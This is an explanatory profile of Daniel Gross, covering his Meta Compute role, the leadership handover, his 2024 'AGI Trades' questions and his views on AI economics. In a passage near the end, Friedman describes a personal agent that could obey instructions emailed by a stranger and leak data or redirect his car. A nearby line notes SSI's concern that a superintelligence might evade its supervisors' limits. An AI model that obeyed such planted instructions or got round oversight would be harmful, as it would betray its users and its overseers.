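Goldman (2026), in *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*, quoted a post in which Gross looked for colleagues who knew about deep learning and semiconductors, but also about commodities, energy, prediction markets and Excel. She took this unusual mix as a sign that Meta wanted to protect itself against swings in power and hardware prices. The post reads more like a job advertisement for a trading firm than for an engineering department, and it recalls the trading desk that Andromeda's small staff had run in 2023.

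After the promotion, Gross and the other head of Meta Compute reported directly to Zuckerberg, according to The Information. When Gross arrived at Meta, he had been expected to work under Wang.

### Whether Andromeda was good preparation

Lane Dilg, a former head of infrastructure policy at OpenAI, told Goldman that Gross was a sensible choice. She thought Meta had begun to treat data centres, chips and power contracts as a portfolio of investments, and Gross had built AI products and assembled a cluster of chips. His record gives her view some support. He and Friedman had committed about $100 million to computing capacity before they knew exactly who would use it, and the investment paid off.

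Meta's scale is very different, though. It expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025. At that rate, it spends what the original Andromeda cluster cost about every six hours. Andromeda also leased its chips from companies that had already found the land and electricity. Meta often has to find them itself, and a mistake about a site in Louisiana is much harder to undo than a lease. Gross's experience was in buying scarce chips quickly, while his new job depends more on forecasting demand several years ahead. Nobody has done that at this scale, and there is no obvious training for it.

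Other observers doubted that the announcement meant much. Meta was already building enormous data centres, including a campus in Louisiana with four million square feet of floor space. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Goldman he at first found the announcement "kind of a head scratcher", and concluded that Zuckerberg was mainly reassuring investors and employees that Meta could still compete. But the change in reporting lines and the creation of a separate group for long-range planning suggest that the announcement was more than publicity.

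The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, made a more serious complaint, predicting that Meta's return on invested capital, its profit for each dollar put into the business, would fall sharply. Meta used to earn very large profits with little heavy equipment, and Burry thought it was throwing that advantage away.

The figures since then give Burry some support. Meta's capital spending was $34.91 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $2.12 billion. In late October the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, citing that shortfall, according to EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026). These figures do not settle the matter, because a data centre costs money for years before it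 earns any. Burry will have been right if returns are still poor once the new sites have been running for a while. Gross's job includes forecasting those returns.

The reports on Meta Compute do not credit Gross personally with any supplier deal. Supplier partnerships are part of his job, but Meta signs contracts of this size as a company, with finance, legal and engineering staff involved, so his role alone is not enough to attribute a particular deal to him.

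### Dina Powell McCormick and the November handover

Zuckerberg gave a third person, Dina Powell McCormick, a large role in Meta Compute. A former Goldman Sachs banker and a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, she became Meta's president and vice chairman on the day he announced the initiative. Her task was to find governments and state investors to help build and finance the data centres. Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026) noted that communities were increasingly worried about how such sites would affect their water and electricity bills.

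Opposition to data centres had grown by the autumn. Rudl (2026) reported in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*, the week after the American midterm elections, that voters in many states had approved nearly all the ballot measures to restrict them. Meta had meanwhile hired political staff from both parties, two of them as vice presidents for "Compute Initiatives". The opposition limits what Gross can plan, because the chips his group reserves are of little use if Meta cannot get permission to build data centres for them.

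On 11 November 2026 Janardhan told staff in a memo that it was "time for Dave to take the lead". David Brown had joined Meta in July after 19 years at Amazon, most recently as a senior vice president in its cloud business. Quasim (2026), in *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down*, reported that Janardhan would leave in 2027, after 17 years at the company. Until then he is to advise Meta Compute and help with the handover, which runs through the first quarter.

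Brown takes over Janardhan's infrastructure work, but apparently not his role as co-leader of Meta Compute. EconoTimes, drawing on CNBC's reporting, says Powell McCormick now leads the initiative with Gross, and Brown oversees infrastructure within it. In January, Janardhan and Gross were the leaders and Powell McCormick worked alongside them, so she now seems to be in charge of more of the project.

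EconoTimes also calls Gross the "technical leader", although Zuckerberg gave the technical work to Janardhan in January. Gross may have taken on some of it since. But Brown spent most of his career running this kind of infrastructure, so the phrase more likely distinguishes Gross from Powell McCormick, whose background is in banking and government.

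## What Gross has said about AI, its economics and its risks

Gross has talked about AI mostly as an investor, and usually with Friedman. Between October 2022 and June 2024, the two gave seven interviews to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery. Thompson (2024), in *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI*, recalled that the series began because all three thought there was too little activity or discussion around AI. He also warned readers that his guests might have invested in the companies they discussed.

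Stratechery's index of the interview series, *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross*, lists the decentralisation of AI and "truly deflationary" software among the topics of the first interview, but does not show which guest held which view. In 2024, Friedman credited Gross with the early observation that written text is the end product of a person's thinking. A model trained on web pages is given the finished answer but none of the steps that led to it, and Gross thought this might explain some of its failures. According to Friedman, AI laboratories were by then looking for ways to supply the missing steps, for example by paying lawyers to write out their reasoning.

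### Eighteen questions about a world with AGI

On 14 January 2024 Gross published "AGI Trades", a web page of 18 questions about markets, energy, jobs and nations. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Gross started from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which he thought could write software like a bright student but could not plan simple tasks. He asked what one should do if its successor could accept a task, work on it for a while and return with results, and everyone could hire a thousand such agents.

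One question was whether copper was mispriced. If agents do a large share of office work, they will need data centres, which use a lot of copper wiring, and new copper mines take many years to open. An investor who believed in AGI but could not tell which AI company would win could buy copper instead.

Gross also considered India, estimating that $250 billion of its exports were in effect GPT-4 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that AI companies charge for. He meant coding and similar services, which foreign clients might soon get from a model for much less. India could lose a major source of income, although its IT companies could also use the models to take on more work.

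He also asked how far workers had needed to move in earlier technological revolutions. He noted that the typist became an executive assistant, and asked whether a software engineer could become a machinist. A typist already knew how an office worked and could add new skills gradually, while a programmer would have to learn a manual trade, probably for lower pay and perhaps in another city.

A fourth question was whether a country with more energy could do without the most advanced chips. China has plenty of electricity but struggles to make these chips. Older chips do less computing per unit of electricity, but a country with cheap power could in principle compensate by running many more of them, if it could make enough and connect them well.

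### How the questions held up

In March 2026 John Coogan, a host of the live technology show TBPN, went through the page as if it were a set of predictions. He was full of admiration and thought Gross should be a household name.

| Question | Coogan's answer two years later |
|---|---|
| Where will the value go? | To infrastructure: Nvidia's market value rose by about $3.2 trillion, while Microsoft's shares rose 4% |
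| Is copper mispriced? | It was: the price went from $3.75 a pound to a record $6.61 |
| If AI becomes an energy game, what is the trade? | Almost any energy company: Vistra, a power producer, returned 321% |
| Which part of a data centre is hardest to scale up? | Probably power transformers, with waits of over three years in some cases |
| Is San Francisco the new Detroit? | The city is booming, and its office vacancy rate fell from 36.9% to 33.5% |
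| How will AI change wealth inequality? | Too soon to tell |
| Can software engineers become machinists? | Not so far |
| Do advanced chips matter if a country has more energy? | Yes |

The India question came closest to a forecast because it included a number. TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross's 2024 AGI predictions scored two years later* (2026) reports that India's large IT firms cut 58,000 jobs in 2024 and 2025, after adding 360,000 in the previous three years. The digest acknowledges that some of the cuts may have followed over-hiring during the pandemic. The cuts reversed only about a sixth of the earlier growth, and job numbers do not measure the firms' exports.

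Gross committed himself to much less by asking questions than he would have by making forecasts. Coogan was not sure whether "the new Detroit" meant the booming city that built America's cars or the hollowed-out one of today, so Gross could have claimed to be right either way. "Is copper mispriced?" doesn't specify a direction, size or date. Copper's price did rise 76%, an apparent success for Gross, but AI is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Coogan said data centres would use half a million tons of copper a year within a few years, while the world uses more than 25 million.

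Coogan's answer on chips is also doubtful. He said nobody had trained a leading model on chips older than the five-nanometre generation, but OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100, a seven-nanometre chip. Older chips are a handicap, but Gross was asking whether cheap energy could make up for it, and two years were probably too short to find out.

Gross deserves credit for his choice of subjects. In early 2024, when many investors were comparing chatbots, he was asking about copper, electricity and data centre parts. He may well have had answers in mind, but he didn't include them. Coogan also said that similar thinking was behind Situational Awareness, an AI investment fund, and that Gross was one of its anchor investors.

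### Six days before SSI

The last of the Stratechery interviews appeared on 13 June 2024, just after Apple had presented Apple Intelligence, a package of AI features. Gross told Thompson that the package reminded him of his own job at Apple. He had run OS Intelligence, an annual project to combine machine-learning work from across the company, and had directed engineers from other executives' teams. In his first months, Apple dropped his team's work shortly before the yearly presentation because it was not good enough, and he remembered this as very painful. He thought the same patience had now helped Apple, because it had watched its rivals make their mistakes in public.

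Gross saw no reason why models running on a phone or laptop could not become very good. He said that a person at rest uses about 100 watts and a MacBook perhaps 80, and that most of the work people do is fairly simple. AI laboratories also had a strong incentive to make their models cheaper to run. The power comparison shows only that such a model is physically possible, since nobody knows how to build a computer as efficient as a brain.

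He admitted that this view was hard to reconcile with the rush to build data centres. He guessed that the cloud's real business would be in hard science, such as new drugs and new kinds of energy. Investors in the telecoms boom of the 1990s could imagine online pet food shops but not social networks, and he suspected that AI investors were missing something similar. He held much the same view in 2026, when he said that mastering physics and biology would be a bigger story than producing software.

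Thompson also asked whether AI was a bubble. Friedman had no doubt that it was. Gross thought it logical to believe so and expected many people to lose their money while a few historic companies emerged, but he did not expect a collapse like the one in 2000. He argued that internet companies then had to wait for customers to get online and could do little to speed that up, whereas people already wanted what AI companies were making, which he called "a factory for intelligence". He saw the main risk as the companies failing to make it, which they had more control over. He thought a disappointing new model might still cause a bad year.

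This reasoning suits SSI, which Gross launched six days later without having mentioned it to Thompson. If demand is certain and the research is the hard part, a laboratory can reasonably put off selling anything. Gross also said in the interview that if all progress stopped that day, people could still build valuable products with existing models, and he wondered why so few were doing it. SSI planned to build no such products itself, but the two positions are compatible, since an investor can want other people to build them.

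The interview and the SSI founders' statement differ more on safety. The founders made safety central to their statement, while Gross did not discuss in the interview whether people could control a superintelligence. This omission is weak evidence of how much he cared about safety, because founders seldom discuss a company before announcing it and Thompson was asking about Apple and the markets.

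### Whether AI will lower prices

By 30 April 2026, when he and Friedman spoke at Stripe's annual conference, Gross was planning Meta's computing capacity. He said he was still trying to work out the basic question of whether AI would push prices up or down. The huge sums under discussion in San Francisco suggested that prices would rise, but he thought history might suggest they would fall.

He compared AI to China's modernisation and its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. He called China "a kind of a super intelligence", loosely meaning a producer that could make things at a lower cost than the West. China's economy grew enormously, yet consumers elsewhere could buy more with their money. Someone across the world could watch the conference live on a $200 phone with a $10-a-month data plan. He guessed that providing this before China's rise would have cost tens or hundreds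 of millions of dollars. If AI does for services what China did for goods, many services should become much cheaper.

John Collison, Stripe's president, objected that an average hides a lot of variation. Televisions have become cheaper while education and healthcare have become more expensive. One cause is what economists call Baumol's cost disease. When wages rise in industries that are becoming more productive, other employers have to pay more to keep their staff, even if their own productivity has not improved. Gross answered "Maybe". He thought the effect would depend on what happened to software wages, and hoped that talented people would leave software for neglected industries such as manufacturing. He said that anyone with total conviction about the outcome should get themselves checked.

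The China comparison also supports the view that AI raises some prices. China's growth made manufactured goods cheaper, but its demand for raw materials helped push up the prices of oil, iron ore and copper. AI is similarly helping to push up the prices of what it consumes, and Friedman advised the audience to buy next year's computer immediately. Gross put spending on AI infrastructure at just under 1% of the world's output and over 2% of America's.

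Even the cheap phone has become a less convincing example. John Collison added that smartphone shipments were falling because data centres were taking the memory chips and making them too expensive for phones.

Gross may still be right in the long run. Companies have to build data centres before they get much work out of them, so AI can raise the prices of memory and electricity for years before it makes services cheaper. Overall inflation also depends on central banks, which can raise or cut interest rates in response.

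### Token budgets, checking and jobs

Gross described a newer problem inside companies, where an employee can now run several agents and spend a great deal on tokens. When Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, suggested $10,000, Gross replied that it would be great if that were all. He said Meta was working out how much each person should be allowed to spend, and that some of the work could go to smaller models or was not worth doing.

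He compared the task to running a hedge fund, where each employee has a strategy and the manager decides how much money to give it. Gross expected companies to use language models to estimate what the tokens were worth. This is harder than judging traders, because a fund can count each trader's profits, while the value of software or a report may not be clear for years. Someone would also have to check the models' estimates.

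When John Collison asked how to automate finance and legal work, Gross saw checking the work as the bottleneck. Programmers can often test code automatically, and a model can learn by trying repeatedly, but a company cannot run its budget a million times to see which version works. People who don't know the background to a piece of work are slow to check it. Collison thought finance was orderly enough for models to practise on, and Friedman agreed that this was possible with good data and a lot of effort. Such training might reduce mistakes, but an auditor would still want someone to take responsibility for the accounts.

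Patrick Collison also asked how many people Google would employ in three years if it employed 100 now. Gross would not speak about Google specifically, but he was not sure large technology companies would shrink. He doubted they were already making all the right products as fast as possible, so they might keep their staff and do more. He also pointed to American estate agents, who survived the internet even though buyers and sellers could now find each other without them. Companies employ many people in similar roles, such as salespeople who guide customers through a large purchase.

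The estate agents are a weaker example than he suggested. He thought they had kept their place without help from regulation, but in 2024 their trade association agreed to pay $418 million to settle claims that its commission rules kept fees high. His first reason is better, though it depends on customers wanting the extra products.

Gross also expected start-ups to last. He said a large company like Meta has a thousand problems and solves perhaps three itself, so it buys solutions to the rest. He thought new companies might do better in industry and energy than in the kinds of software that had suited them in 2015.

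### Safety as a limit on sales

At the same event Gross said that in the first quarter of 2026, safety had begun to limit how quickly large businesses adopted AI, and that the people running those businesses were suddenly afraid. He expected consumers to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

The specific warnings about personal agents came from Friedman. He had connected one to his home cameras and his car, but would not let it read his email, because a stranger could email instructions that the agent might obey. The agent could then reveal his private information or redirect the car.

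A company considering such an agent wants to know whether it will leak data, follow a stranger's orders or damage records. The company can limit the agent's access, require approval for important actions, or refuse to buy it. SSI was concerned about a system far more capable than the people supervising it, which might get around such limits and do irreversible harm.

AI companies lose sales when cautious customers hold back, which gives them a commercial reason to make their agents safer. SSI's founders, however, saw commercial pressure as a danger to safety and tried to keep it out of their company. Making agents safe and controlling a superintelligence both require a model to do what people intend, but building an agent that a bank can trust with its invoices would not show that anyone could control a superintelligence.

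### Catastrophic risk and AI law

Gross has said very little in public about catastrophic risk, AI legislation or alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The closest he has come to a statement on catastrophic risk and alignment is SSI's founding text, but he issued it with Sutskever and Levy, so it is hard to tell which parts reflect his own thinking. When he told Thompson that he was "not suggesting that progress should be stopped", he was clarifying a hypothetical example about products, not discussing a proposed pause. His jobs at SSI and Meta are not evidence of his opinions on these subjects either.

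At Stripe, Patrick Collison offered Gross a choice of topics that included the contested issue of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Gross chose the appearance of data centres. He thought companies should spend a little more to make them attractive, and mentioned a Nordic power plant with a built-in ski slope. But he did not think beauty would overcome local opposition. He thought AI companies, including Meta, would have to "earn the right" to build by bringing economic benefits to the towns affected.
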